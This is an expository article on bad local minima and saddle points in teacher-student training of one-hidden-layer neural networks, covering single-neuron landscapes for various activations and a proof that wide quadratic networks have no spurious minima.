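# Bad local minima in teacher-student training of neural networks

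## Stationary points and the teacher-student setup

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that make the loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a short step downhill. On a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, gradient descent leads to the best possible weights. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and it may have bad local minima, which are points where every small step increases the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

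On ordinary data it is hard to tell whether a local minimum is bad, because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. In the teacher-student setup, a fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second network, the student, is trained to reproduce them. A student large enough to represent the teacher can reach zero loss, so gradient descent has failed if it stops at a point with positive loss. Researchers can search for such points, classify them and sometimes prove that none exist.

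### Network, loss, gradient and Hessian

The networks in question have one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates, a network with m hidden neurons outputs

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x).

Neuron j takes the inner product of x with its weight vector w_j, applies an activation function σ, and adds the result to the network's output with weight a_j. Three kinds of activation matter here: the quadratic z²; smooth functions such as erf and tanh; and the ReLU, max(z, 0), which has a kink at zero.

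Given n training pairs (x_i, y_i), the empirical loss is the average of ½(f(x_i) − y_i)² over the sample (some authors drop the ½). The population loss replaces the sample average by an expectation over the input distribution, as if data were unlimited:

L(W) = ½ E[(f(x) − y)²],

where W stands for all the weight vectors together. The gradient collects the first derivatives of L. With every output weight equal to one, the part that belongs to neuron j is

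∂L/∂w_j = E[(f(x) − y) σ′(w_j·x) x].

A stationary point, or critical point, is a W at which all of these are zero. At such a point, the error times a neuron's slope times an input coordinate averages to zero for every neuron and every coordinate. The error itself need not be zero, which is why bad local minima can exist.

The Hessian is the md by md matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along perpendicular directions. For a smooth activation, the block for neurons j and k is E[σ′(w_j·x) σ′(w_k·x) xxᵀ], plus E[(f(x) − y) σ″(w_j·x) xxᵀ] when j = k. The first term, taken over all neurons, gives a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so negative curvature can come only from the second term, which contains the error f(x) − y and is therefore zero at a perfect fit.

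### Kinds of stationary point

Small examples in two variables show what can happen. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, a survey, start from the loss (1 − aw)², which belongs to a network with one linear neuron, one output weight and one data point. The gradient vanishes wherever aw = 1. The loss is zero there, so these points are global minima. It also vanishes at a = w = 0, where the loss is 1 and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2: the loss rises along a = −w and falls along a = w. The origin is therefore a saddle, and since it has a direction of negative curvature it is a strict saddle. (Under the usual definition a local maximum with negative curvature counts as a strict saddle too.)

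*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses the function u²/2 + v⁴/4 − v²/2. Its stationary points are a strict saddle at the origin and two minima at v = 1 and v = −1, which are equally deep and therefore both global. Adding v/10 tilts the surface, so that the minimum near v = −1.05 has value about −0.35 and the one near v = 0.95 has value about −0.15. The second is now a spurious (or "bad") local minimum, meaning a local minimum whose loss is higher than that of the global minimum. The broader term "spurious stationary point" covers every stationary point that is not a global minimum, including saddles and maxima.

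Second derivatives do not always determine the type of a stationary point. The loss u² + 3v⁴ + 4v³ has derivative 12v²(v + 1) in v, so its stationary points are the global minimum at (0, −1) and the origin. The curvatures at the origin are 2 and 0, so no direction curves downward. The origin is still a saddle, though not a strict one, because the loss decreases as v moves from 0 to negative values with u fixed at 0.

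### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The strongest result one can prove about a loss is that it has no spurious stationary points. A weaker result is that it has no spurious local minima, which makes the landscape benign. A separate result is that all its saddles are strict. A fourth is that it has no spurious valleys. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) takes the set of all weights with loss at most c and calls a connected component of that set a spurious valley if it contains no global minimum. Having no spurious valleys means that from every starting point, some continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever rising.

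Every loss in the table has a spurious stationary point. On the other three properties they differ.

| Loss | No spurious local minimum | All saddles strict | No spurious valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − aw)² | yes | yes | yes |
| u²/2 + v⁴/4 − v²/2 + v/10 | no | yes | no |
| u² + 3v⁴ + 4v³ | yes | no | yes |
| (1 − aw²)² | no | no | yes |
| v² + (u⁴ + 3u²)/(1 + u⁴) | yes | yes | no |

The last two rows show that a bad local minimum and a spurious valley can each occur without the other. The loss (1 − aw²)² belongs to a single quadratic neuron whose output weight also trains. The point w = 0, a = −1 is a bad local minimum because the loss there is 1, and any small change leaves aw² at or below zero, so the loss cannot drop below 1 nearby. There is no spurious valley, because a can increase from −1 to a positive value without changing the loss while w stays at zero, and a change in w then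 takes the loss down to zero. In the last row, the loss rises from the global minimum at the origin to a ridge near u = ±1.18, then decreases towards 1 as u goes to ±∞. The region beyond the ridge is a spurious valley with no minimum, because the loss never reaches 1 there. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, draw the same distinction and correct an earlier lemma which said that every spurious valley contains a spurious minimum.

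Because of this confusion, researchers accepted for years a theorem that a sufficiently wide sigmoid network has no bad local minima. As Sun and colleagues explain, the proof showed only that a strictly descending path to a global minimum starts arbitrarily close to any point. Such a path exists near the flat minimum of (1 − aw²)² (moving w slightly off zero, then raising a), but that minimum is still bad. A counterexample later refuted the theorem itself.

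### Why strict saddles matter less than minima

Near a strict saddle, the loss looks like u² − v². Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) work through this example in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. With step size ¼, each step of gradient descent halves u and multiplies v by 3/2. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with v exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start. Starting from v = 10⁻⁶, it is one unit away from the saddle after about 34 steps.

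Lee and colleagues proved a version of this. Gradient descent from a random start converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero if the loss is twice continuously differentiable, its gradient changes at a rate of at most some constant K, and the step size is below 1/K. By the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems, the points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has no volume. A gradient step with size below 1/K is a smooth invertible map, so the set of points that land on this surface after any number of steps has no volume either.

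The first theorem handled at most countably many saddles, but neural networks have saddles in continuous families. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed that limit. The theorem also required a constant K, which doesn't exist for the population loss of a quadratic network because the loss is a fourth-degree polynomial and its gradient changes faster and faster as the weights grow. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, remove this requirement by showing that, for any twice continuously differentiable loss, almost every constant step size avoids strict saddles. Some step sizes can still fail, and they construct a loss for which a step size of exactly 1 moves every point farther than 2 from the origin onto a saddle in a single step. Muşat and Boumal (2026), in *A non-autonomous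 center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, extend the guarantee to step sizes that shrink towards zero.

These theorems do not guarantee that gradient descent converges, since the weights may run off to infinity. They also do not cover saddles that are not strict. On u² + 3v⁴ + 4v³, gradient descent with small steps from any point in the half-plane v > 0 converges to the saddle at the origin, even though the function has no bad local minimum. For this reason, Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, prove "all local minima are global" and "all saddles are strict" as separate properties.

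Even when gradient descent avoids saddles in the limit, it can take very long to escape them. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth loss in d variables on which gradient descent passes close to d saddles in turn, each taking a constant factor longer to escape than the last. Starting from a uniformly random point in a cube, gradient descent needs exponentially many steps in d. Adding a little random noise to the iterate whenever the gradient becomes small makes the number of steps polynomial in d.

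### The teacher-student model

The teacher has m* hidden neurons with weight vectors w*₁, …, w*_{m*}, and the label of an input is its output:

y = σ(w*₁·x) + … + σ(w*_{m*}·x).

The student has the same form as the teacher, with m neurons and trainable vectors w₁, …, w_m. Each of the d input coordinates is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, so w_j·x and w*_r·x are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the inner products of the weight vectors. The population loss therefore depends only on those inner products. With two student vectors and two fixed teacher vectors, seven of the inner products can vary, however large d is.

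Averaging over Gaussian inputs also smooths out the kink of the ReLU, except where a student weight vector is zero, so theorems about ReLU students often exclude that case.

Most of the theory sets all teacher and student output weights to one and trains only the hidden layer. This can remove bad minima. In the quadratic example above, fixing a at one turns the bad minimum at w = 0 into a local maximum. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) maps the loss for a student with two ReLU neurons learning from a teacher with two, and finds that all local minima are global when the teacher's output weights share a sign. When the signs differ, there are also local minima where both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched.

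At matched width, m = m*, the student can copy the teacher, so the global minimum of the loss is zero. A wider student can also copy the teacher if σ(0) = 0, as for z², erf, tanh and ReLU, by setting the input weights of its extra neurons to zero. With a sigmoid activation, each of these neurons would still add ½ to the output if its output weight were one. Whenever the student can copy the teacher, any stationary point with positive loss is spurious. If the student is narrower than the teacher, the lowest possible loss is generally positive and unknown, so a positive loss no longer shows that a stationary point is spurious.

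### Permutations and symmetric stationary points

Swapping w₁ and w₂ does not change the student's output, so a matched student whose teacher has m distinct neurons has at least m! global minima. That is 6 for three neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. These minima differ only in the order of the neurons, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches.

The symmetry also creates stationary points, which are usually spurious if the teacher's neurons are distinct. When w₁ = w₂, the two neurons receive the same gradient, so gradient descent keeps them equal. A point that minimizes the loss among configurations with w₁ = w₂ therefore has zero gradient in the full weight space too. Symmetry does not determine the curvature in the directions that separate the two neurons. If the curvature is negative in some such direction, the point is a strict saddle. If it is positive in all of them, the point is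 a bad local minimum.

Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, studied these merged configurations in networks whose output weights also train. Both outcomes are possible, and for a layer of five neurons their lower bound on the number of points with a single merged pair is twice the number of global minima. The smallest ReLU example comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, with two student neurons and two teacher neurons. Both students lie on the bisector of the angle between the teacher vectors, and the stationarity condition fixes only the sum of their lengths. The saddles therefore form a continuous segment, a case the first avoidance theorem did not cover.

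### Two meanings of overparameterised

An overparameterised student has more hidden neurons than its teacher, m > m*. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, prefer this definition because it compares the student with the function that generated the data. Elsewhere, "overparameterised" usually means having more parameters than training samples. Du and Lee use the term for either of two other conditions on a quadratic network, m ≥ d and m(m + 1)/2 > n.

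A student can have more neurons than its teacher without having more weights than training samples, and vice versa. With input dimension d = 100 and 10,000 samples, a student of 20 neurons is overparameterised relative to a teacher of 2, but it has only 2,000 weights. With 400 samples, a student of 5 neurons has 500 weights, more than the number of samples, but it is the same width as a teacher of 5.

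### Where the model comes from and what it omits

The setup comes from the statistical physics of learning. In the 1990s, physicists including Biehl, Schwarze, Saad and Solla studied networks with very many inputs and a few hidden neurons, called soft committee machines when all output weights equal one. They used a closed set of differential equations to track the inner products between weight vectors, which they called order parameters. Goldt and colleagues later proved that these equations describe training exactly in the limit of large d, for activations with bounded derivatives. The equations reproduce the well-known long plateau in training, where every student neuron resembles every teacher neuron equally, and the specialisation that follows, when each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang and colleagues, 2026)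 uses the same approach to classify the minima of ReLU students.

The model has only one hidden layer and usually no label noise. Independent label noise of variance s² adds a constant to the population loss, so it doesn't move the stationary points, but it does change training. For erf students that see each example once, Goldt and colleagues find a final error of about (s²η/2π)(m − m* + m*/√3) at small step size η, so each surplus neuron slightly increases the error.

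The largest omission in this theory is real data. Arjevani and colleagues can list every stationary point of a quadratic student when the inputs are Gaussian. They prove that general input distributions, even ones with independent coordinates, typically produce exponentially more stationary points, and they warn against theory that relies on Gaussian data alone.

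## One student neuron and one teacher neuron

The smallest teacher-student problem has one neuron on each side. Write v for the teacher's weight vector, which has length one, and w for the student's. With Gaussian inputs and output weights of one, as before, the population loss is

L(w) = ½ E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²].

What stationary points it has besides the global minimum at w = v depends on the activation.

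### Strictly increasing activations

Suppose first that σ has a positive derivative everywhere, as tanh, erf, the sigmoid and softplus do. The inner product of the gradient with w − v is

∇L(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) (w·x − v·x) σ′(w·x)].

Because σ is increasing, the first two factors have the same sign for every input, and the third is positive. The product is zero only when w·x = v·x, which has probability zero if w ≠ v. The inner product is therefore positive at every w other than v, so the gradient is nonzero there and the loss has no spurious stationary points. A small enough gradient step from any such w also brings it closer to v.

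The derivative of σ must be positive, which is a slightly stronger condition than σ being strictly increasing. For example, σ(z) = z³ is strictly increasing, but σ′(0) = 0. When w = 0, every w·x is zero, so the origin is a stationary point with positive loss, specifically a non-strict saddle.

The speed of training depends on how small σ′ can get. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, prove that if σ′ stays between some γ > 0 and a finite upper bound, gradient descent with a small step size η converges to v from any start, and each step multiplies |w − v|² by about 1 − γ²η. A "leaky" ReLU, which has slope γ instead of zero on the negative side, satisfies this condition. Tanh and the sigmoid don't, because their slopes approach zero for large inputs, so a student with a very long weight vector can be slow to converge.

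The sign argument barely depends on the Gaussian assumption. On any finite sample labelled by the teacher, the same sum is zero only if w·x_i = v·x_i for every example, so every stationary point of the empirical loss fits the sample perfectly. With noisy labels, a perfect fit usually doesn't exist, but Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) adapt the argument in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*. They find that, given enough samples, the empirical loss has only one local minimum within a bounded ball, and that this minimum is close to v.

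### The quadratic activation

The function z² decreases for negative z, so the sign argument fails. The loss also has a second global minimum at w = −v, because w and −w give the same output. The Gaussian averages E[(w·x)⁴] = 3|w|⁴ and E[(w·x)²(v·x)²] = |w|² + 2(w·v)² give

2L(w) = 3|w|⁴ + 3 − 2(|w|² + 2(w·v)²),

∇L(w) = (6|w|² − 2)w − 4(w·v)v.

If w·v is not zero, a vanishing gradient forces w to be a multiple of v, and then |w| = 1. If w·v = 0, either w = 0 or |w|² = 1/3. That is the full list, and the Hessian, 12wwᵀ + (6|w|² − 2)I − 4vvᵀ, settles the type of each point:

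| Stationary point | Loss | Curvatures |
|---|---|---|
| w = v and w = −v | 0 | 12 along v, 4 in all other directions |
| w = 0 | 3/2 | −6 along v, −2 in all other directions |
| w perpendicular to v, with \|w\|² = 1/3 | 4/3 | −4 along v, 4 along w, 0 in the remaining d − 2 |

So the landscape is benign and every saddle is strict. The zero curvatures in the last row are for movement along the ring of saddles. *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) gives the same list. Signal processing researchers have long studied this problem as phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their sign or phase. For complex-valued signals, the ring has radius 1/√2 instead of 1/√3 (*A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval*, 2016).

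A random start in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to v, with a cosine of about 1/√d, so training begins close to the directions that lead to the ring. Each gradient step multiplies w·v by 1 + 6η(1 − |w|²), which is 1 + 4η at the ring, so growth by a factor of √d takes a time proportional to only log d. *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (2022) proves that the landscape is also good when the loss is computed on about d log d Gaussian samples.

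### ReLU

A ReLU student has slope zero on the half of the inputs where w·x is negative. On the other half the three factors above still multiply to a positive number, apart from a set of probability zero, so for every w other than 0 and v the gradient is non-zero. Only the origin remains. With θ the angle between w and v, the loss is

L(w) = ¼ + |w|²/4 − (|w|/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The last bracket is positive for every angle except θ = π, so the loss falls immediately as the student leaves the origin in any direction except the one exactly opposite to v. The slope is ½ towards v and about 0.16 at right angles to it. The origin is therefore a kink in the surface, not a local minimum. A student that starts exactly there can still get stuck if the software defines the ReLU's derivative at 0 as 0.

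Away from the origin the gradient is

∇L(w) = ½(1 − sin θ/(π|w|)) w − ((π − θ)/2π) v.

Each downhill step adds a positive multiple of v to w, which turns w towards v, unless w lies on the ray opposite to v. On that ray the gradient is w/2, so gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimal steps) takes w to the origin. A random start has probability zero of being on that ray. Yehudai and Shamir prove that gradient flow from every other start converges to v exponentially fast, and they extend this to other spherically symmetric inputs with enough density near the origin.

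### Labels that no neuron can fit

All of this relies on a teacher neuron producing the labels. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed that a single sigmoid neuron can have bad local minima without one. Their smallest example has one weight, w, and two training pairs, (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25). The neuron fits the first pair at w ≈ 0.02 and the second at w ≈ −1.57. At w = −1.57, its output on the first pair is almost exactly zero and hardly changes with w, so that pair adds a nearly constant error and almost no gradient. The summed squared error has a local minimum of about 0.30 there, while the global minimum is about 0.064, near w = 0.01.

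The same construction gives exponentially many local minima in higher dimensions. If each of d coordinates has its own copy of the two pairs, with zeros in the other coordinates, the error is a sum of d functions, each depending on a different weight. Each weight can be at either of its two minima, so there are 2^d local minima, of which one is global. Auer and colleagues show that with n examples there can be at least ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, or ten billion for 100 examples in 10 dimensions.

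These minima come from combining the squared loss with a bounded activation. If cross-entropy replaces the squared loss, the error of a sigmoid neuron is convex even on labels it cannot fit. If some weight vector fits the labels and the activation is non-decreasing, the error never rises along the straight line from any starting point to that vector. A single neuron with a non-decreasing activation and teacher labels therefore has no spurious valleys, whatever the inputs. It can still have flat bad minima, as a ReLU neuron does on some inputs.

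### Unsuitable inputs and activations

Yehudai and Shamir construct such inputs. Each input is one of d unit vectors along the coordinate axes, with its sign chosen according to the distribution of the initial weights so that the student starts out inactive on it with probability at least one half. When the student is inactive on an input, the corresponding weight coordinate receives no gradient and never moves. With probability at least 1 − e^(−d/4), at least a quarter of the coordinates stay stuck, and the loss never falls below 1/(8d), which is a quarter of the loss of a student that always outputs zero. A strictly increasing activation would avoid this problem on the same inputs because its slope is never zero.

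The quadratic case shows that the landscape can be good even when the activation is not an increasing function. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) warns that other non-monotonic activations can produce many bad minima, and derives conditions under which gradient descent still converges. The paper is motivated by SiLU and GELU, two popular activations that dip below zero before they rise.

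An activation that oscillates fast creates a different obstacle. For σ(z) = cos(kz), the direction of the teacher affects the loss only through the terms exp(−k²|w − v|²/2) and exp(−k²|w + v|²/2). When k² is of order d, both terms are exponentially small in d unless w is near v or −v. Elsewhere the gradient barely depends on v, and a tiny amount of noise hides that dependence. Yehudai and Shamir quote an exponential bound of this type for periodic activations in general. With unit-length teachers, the bound requires fast oscillation, because at k = 1 the variance of the gradient over random teachers falls only as 1/d.

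### Adding a bias

With a bias b, the student outputs σ(w·x + b), so the bias acts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Strictly increasing activations still have a good landscape, because the sign argument still applies. For ReLU the bias matters, because a sufficiently negative bias can make the neuron output zero on every input.

*Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) classifies the stationary points for inputs that fill a ball of radius c. Apart from the origin, they are the teacher and the neurons that are inactive on the whole ball, which have either −b/|w| ≥ c, or w = 0 and b < 0. The inactive neurons form a flat region with positive volume, so a random start can land in it. If all weights, including the bias, start uniformly between −1 and 1 and the inputs fill a small ball of radius ε, gradient descent stays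 at its starting point with probability at least ½ − ε√d. The flat region is not a spurious valley, by the straight-line argument, but gradient descent cannot leave it because the gradient there is zero.

Starting the bias at zero avoids that failure. But if the teacher's bias is so negative that its output is nonzero only on a thin cap of the ball, gradient flow still fails to converge to the teacher with probability close to one half. For uniform inputs this matters little, because a student that outputs zero already has almost no loss. Vardi and colleagues also prove that if the initial loss is below that of the zero function, gradient descent with small steps keeps it below, never reaches the flat region, and converges to the teacher exponentially fast. When the teacher's bias is not too negative, a small random w with zero bias meets this condition with probability exponentially close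 to one in d.

Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so every neuron with w ≠ 0 is active on some of them. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* analyses this case with an output weight a that is always optimal for the current w and b. The loss then depends only on the angle θ and the kink position k = −b/|w|, the signed distance from the origin to the boundary where the neuron switches on. Up to a constant factor, the loss is one minus the squared cosine similarity between the two neurons' outputs. The loss surface shows no spurious local minima, and all simulated students reach the teacher.

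From a large starting angle, though, the kink first travels far out and only later returns. A neuron with its kink at k = 5 responds to about three Gaussian inputs in ten million, so on a training set of 10,000 it almost certainly responds to none and stays where it is. The paper's experiments with 10,000 inputs and ordinary gradient flow on all weights support this. Success depended strongly on the starting angle, and failed neurons ended up outside the range of the data.

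Every student that started with the wrong output sign (a = −0.1, with |w| = 0.1 and b = 0) failed, whatever its starting angle. This happens because gradient flow keeps a² − |w|² − b² constant. The constant is zero here, so a cannot pass through zero unless w and b are also zero. The student's output therefore never becomes positive, while the teacher's is never negative. According to Sun and colleagues, a neuron with a trainable output weight and a single training example has no bad local minima exactly when σ has no local maximum or minimum at a point where it equals zero. ReLU and z² do not meet this condition, but z² + 1 and all strictly increasing functions do.

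### Several students for one teacher

Now let m ≥ 2 ReLU neurons, again without biases and with output weights of one, learn from the single teacher neuron. The students match the teacher whenever their weight vectors all point along v and have lengths that add up to one. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, prove that gradient descent from a small random start still converges to zero loss, but slowly. After T steps the loss is of order T⁻³, whereas the loss of a single student falls at least exponentially, as exp(−Ω(T)). They also prove a matching lower bound on the loss under gradient flow for every m ≥ 2.

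Two student neurons placed symmetrically about v show why an extra neuron slows training. The sum of their vectors approaches v exponentially fast, which leaves w₁ = v/2 + su and w₂ = v/2 − su, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v and s measures how far apart they are. The student network is then wrong only on inputs that activate one neuron and not the other. These inputs fill a wedge with width proportional to s, and the squared error inside it is proportional to s², so the loss is proportional to s³ (for small s it is 4s³/3π). The gradient that pulls the neurons together is proportional to s², so it shrinks as they get closer. Solving for s gives s ≈ π/(2t) and a loss of about π²/(6t³), where t is the step size times the number of steps. A single student neuron near v has loss |w − v|²/4, which falls as e^(−t). At t = 100 the pair still has a loss of about 10⁻⁶, while the single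 neuron's loss has shrunk by a factor of about 10⁴³.

Students that start identical, or exactly parallel to v, avoid the slowdown, but random initialization produces either case with probability zero. The proof requires initial weights smaller than about m^(−4226), which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to represent even when m = 2. In Xu and Du's experiments, the T⁻³ rate appears at an ordinary initial scale of 0.1. The theorem covers training from the tiny initial weights in the proof and does not rule out bad local minima elsewhere in the landscape.

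## Quadratic networks at least as wide as the input

A student with activation z² and at least as many hidden neurons as input coordinates (m ≥ d) has no bad local minima on any data set, and all its saddles are strict. The labels need not come from a teacher, so the teacher's width doesn't matter. Each step of the short proof uses a property of z² that other activations lack.

### A convex loss underneath a non-convex one

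A quadratic neuron outputs (w_j·x)², which equals xᵀw_jw_jᵀx. With output weights of one, the student therefore outputs

f(x) = m xᵀAx, where A = (w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_mw_mᵀ)/m.

The student's output depends on its weights only through the d by d matrix A, which is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The teacher has a matrix A* of the same kind, and its label for an input x is m*xᵀA*x.

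The output xᵀAx is a sum of the products x_ix_k, each multiplied by an entry of A, so it is linear in A and the squared error is convex in A. The loss is not convex in the weights W, because if W fits the labels perfectly, so does −W, but the network halfway between them always outputs zero.

The positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set, so a search over A alone would never meet a bad local minimum. Training the weights instead might create one. When m ≥ d, training the weights excludes no candidate A, because every positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of at most d terms wwᵀ, one per eigenvector. A student with ten neurons and ten inputs can therefore copy a quadratic teacher with a thousand neurons. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020) point out in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks* that neurons beyond the d-th add nothing to what the network can compute.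 If the output weights may take either sign, one could also skip gradient descent, fit A by least squares on the products x_ix_k, and get the neurons from its eigenvectors.

### The proof

Write the weight vectors side by side as the columns of a d by m matrix W, so that mA = WWᵀ, and define

G = E[(f(x) − y) xxᵀ],

where E averages over the training sample or over the input distribution. Up to a factor m, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to A. The gradient for neuron j is 2Gw_j, so W is a stationary point exactly when GW = 0.

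Suppose first that the columns of W span the d-dimensional input space. Then GW = 0 implies G = 0. A convex function has its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so W is a global minimum.

Now suppose that the columns span fewer than d directions. Since there are at least d of them, they are linearly dependent, and some vector z of length one, with m coordinates, satisfies Wz = 0. Pick any input direction b and move every neuron a little along it, from w_j to w_j + εz_jb. The terms of order ε in WWᵀ cancel because Wz = 0, which leaves

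WWᵀ + ε²bbᵀ.

The student's output grows by exactly ε²(b·x)², as if the student had acquired an extra neuron with weight vector εb. The loss changes by ε²bᵀGb plus a term of order ε⁴. If bᵀGb is negative for some b, the loss curves downward along this perturbation and W is a strict saddle. If it is negative for no b, then G is positive semidefinite. In that case, for any other positive semidefinite matrix B, convexity gives

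loss(B) ≥ loss(A) + m tr(G(B − A)) = loss(A) + m tr(GB) ≥ loss(A).

The equality holds because GW = 0 implies GA = 0, and the last step holds because the trace of a product of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. So W is a global minimum.

Every stationary point is therefore either a global minimum or a strict saddle. When m > d, the columns of W are always dependent, so the first case is needed only when m = d. Du and Lee attribute the result for m ≥ d + 1 to earlier work on matrix factorisation.

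For example, let d = m = 2, let the inputs be Gaussian, and let the teacher's two neurons point along the axes, so that y = x₁² + x₂². Putting both student neurons at (√(2/3), 0) gives a merged configuration of the kind that permutation symmetry produces. It is a stationary point with loss 4/3, and G has the eigenvalue −8/3 along the second axis. The vector z is (1, −1)/√2, so the perturbation changes the neurons' second coordinates to ε/√2 and −ε/√2. The loss becomes 4/3 − (8/3)ε² + (3/2)ε⁴, and gradient descent escapes once the neurons' second coordinates differ.

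The end of the proof is even shorter with teacher labels. The loss equals ½ tr(G(mA − m*A*)), which reduces to −(m*/2) tr(GA*) because GA = 0. If G is positive semidefinite, this is at most zero. The loss is also nonnegative, so it is zero.

### Which losses, labels and output weights

Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, proved two theorems of this type for the squared loss with fixed output weights. One covers arbitrary inputs and labels, and requires at least d positive and at least d negative output weights, hence m ≥ 2d. The network needs output weights of both signs to fit labels of both signs, and the proof also uses both. If the positive neurons and the negative neurons are each linearly dependent, applying the perturbation to the positive ones shows that G is positive semidefinite,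 and applying it to the negative ones shows that −G is too, so G = 0. If either group spans all d directions, G = 0 follows directly from GW = 0.

On a finite sample, G = 0 means that the matrices x_ix_iᵀ, each multiplied by the student's error on example i, add up to zero. For almost every choice of up to d(d+1)/2 inputs, these matrices are linearly independent, so every error must be zero. With d = 20, for example, a student with 20 positive and 20 negative neurons can fit almost any 210 inputs with any labels, even random ones, and its training loss has no bad local minima.

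Their other theorem needs only m ≥ d, but the labels must come from a quadratic teacher whose non-zero output weights all have one sign, and the student must have at least d non-zero output weights, all of that sign. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's neurons span all d directions and that n lies between d and a constant times d². The short argument for teacher labels needs neither assumption to reach zero training loss. (Whether zero training loss also means that the student has recovered the teacher does depend on n.)

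Since gradient descent can be slow to escape even strict saddles, Soltanolkotabi and colleagues add a quantitative version for Gaussian inputs, m > d and n between constant multiples of d log d and d². Take all output weights equal to one and let T be the sum of the squared lengths of the teacher's weight vectors. With high probability, any point with gradient norm at most ε_g and no curvature below −ε_H has loss at most

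ε_g max(√(1 + 14T), 4ε_g) + ½ε_H T.

Several known algorithms, including gradient descent with added noise, find such a point in polynomial time.

Du and Lee return to output weights of one and generalise the loss. Their first theorem holds for m ≥ d, any data, and any loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the network's output, such as the logistic loss. It also allows weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)|W|² on the squared length of all the weights. Because |W|² = m tr A, this penalty is linear in A, so it adds (λ/2)I to G and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Weight decay also stops the weights from diverging whenever the loss itself is bounded below, which the strict saddle property alone does not guarantee.

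The trace of a positive semidefinite matrix equals its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and penalising the nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices. Weight decay therefore pushes a wide student towards functions that a narrow one could compute. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Nuclear Route* to calculate the test error of the global minima for Gaussian inputs, in the limit where d is large and n grows like d². If the penalty strength is adjusted to the width, the error is the same for every m ≥ d. Gradient descent at d = 300 closely matched the calculation.

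A benign landscape does not guarantee a good fit. A quadratic student whose output weights are all one can never output a negative number. Under Du and Lee's theorem, gradient descent finds the best function this student can represent, but if most labels are negative, even that function fits poorly.

### When the sample is small

Du and Lee's second theorem covers some students narrower than the input. It replaces the condition m ≥ d with m(m+1)/2 > n, which is weaker when n is small relative to d². For example, with d = 100 and n = 1,000, 45 neurons are enough. However, the theorem applies to a loss with an extra term tr(CWWᵀ), where C is a small random positive semidefinite matrix.

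For m < d the danger is a stationary point whose m weight vectors are linearly independent. They leave some input directions uncovered, so GW = 0 does not force G = 0, and there is no z with which to test the uncovered directions. Du and Lee show that such points almost never exist, by counting dimensions. With the extra term, the stationarity condition is

(G + (λ/2)I + C)W = 0.

If the columns of W were independent, the symmetric matrix in brackets would send an m-dimensional space to zero, which requires it to satisfy m(m+1)/2 independent conditions. (For m = d, it must be the zero matrix, which has d(d+1)/2 free entries.) G is a combination of the n fixed matrices x_ix_iᵀ, so training can adjust it in at most n ways. If m(m+1)/2 exceeds n, some of the conditions constrain C alone, and the set of matrices C that meet them has zero volume. A random C fails them with probability one. The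 columns of W are then dependent at every stationary point, so z exists and the argument with the extra neuron applies as before.

The perturbation raises the minimum loss by at most δ|W|², where W is a minimiser of the original loss and δ is an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of C.

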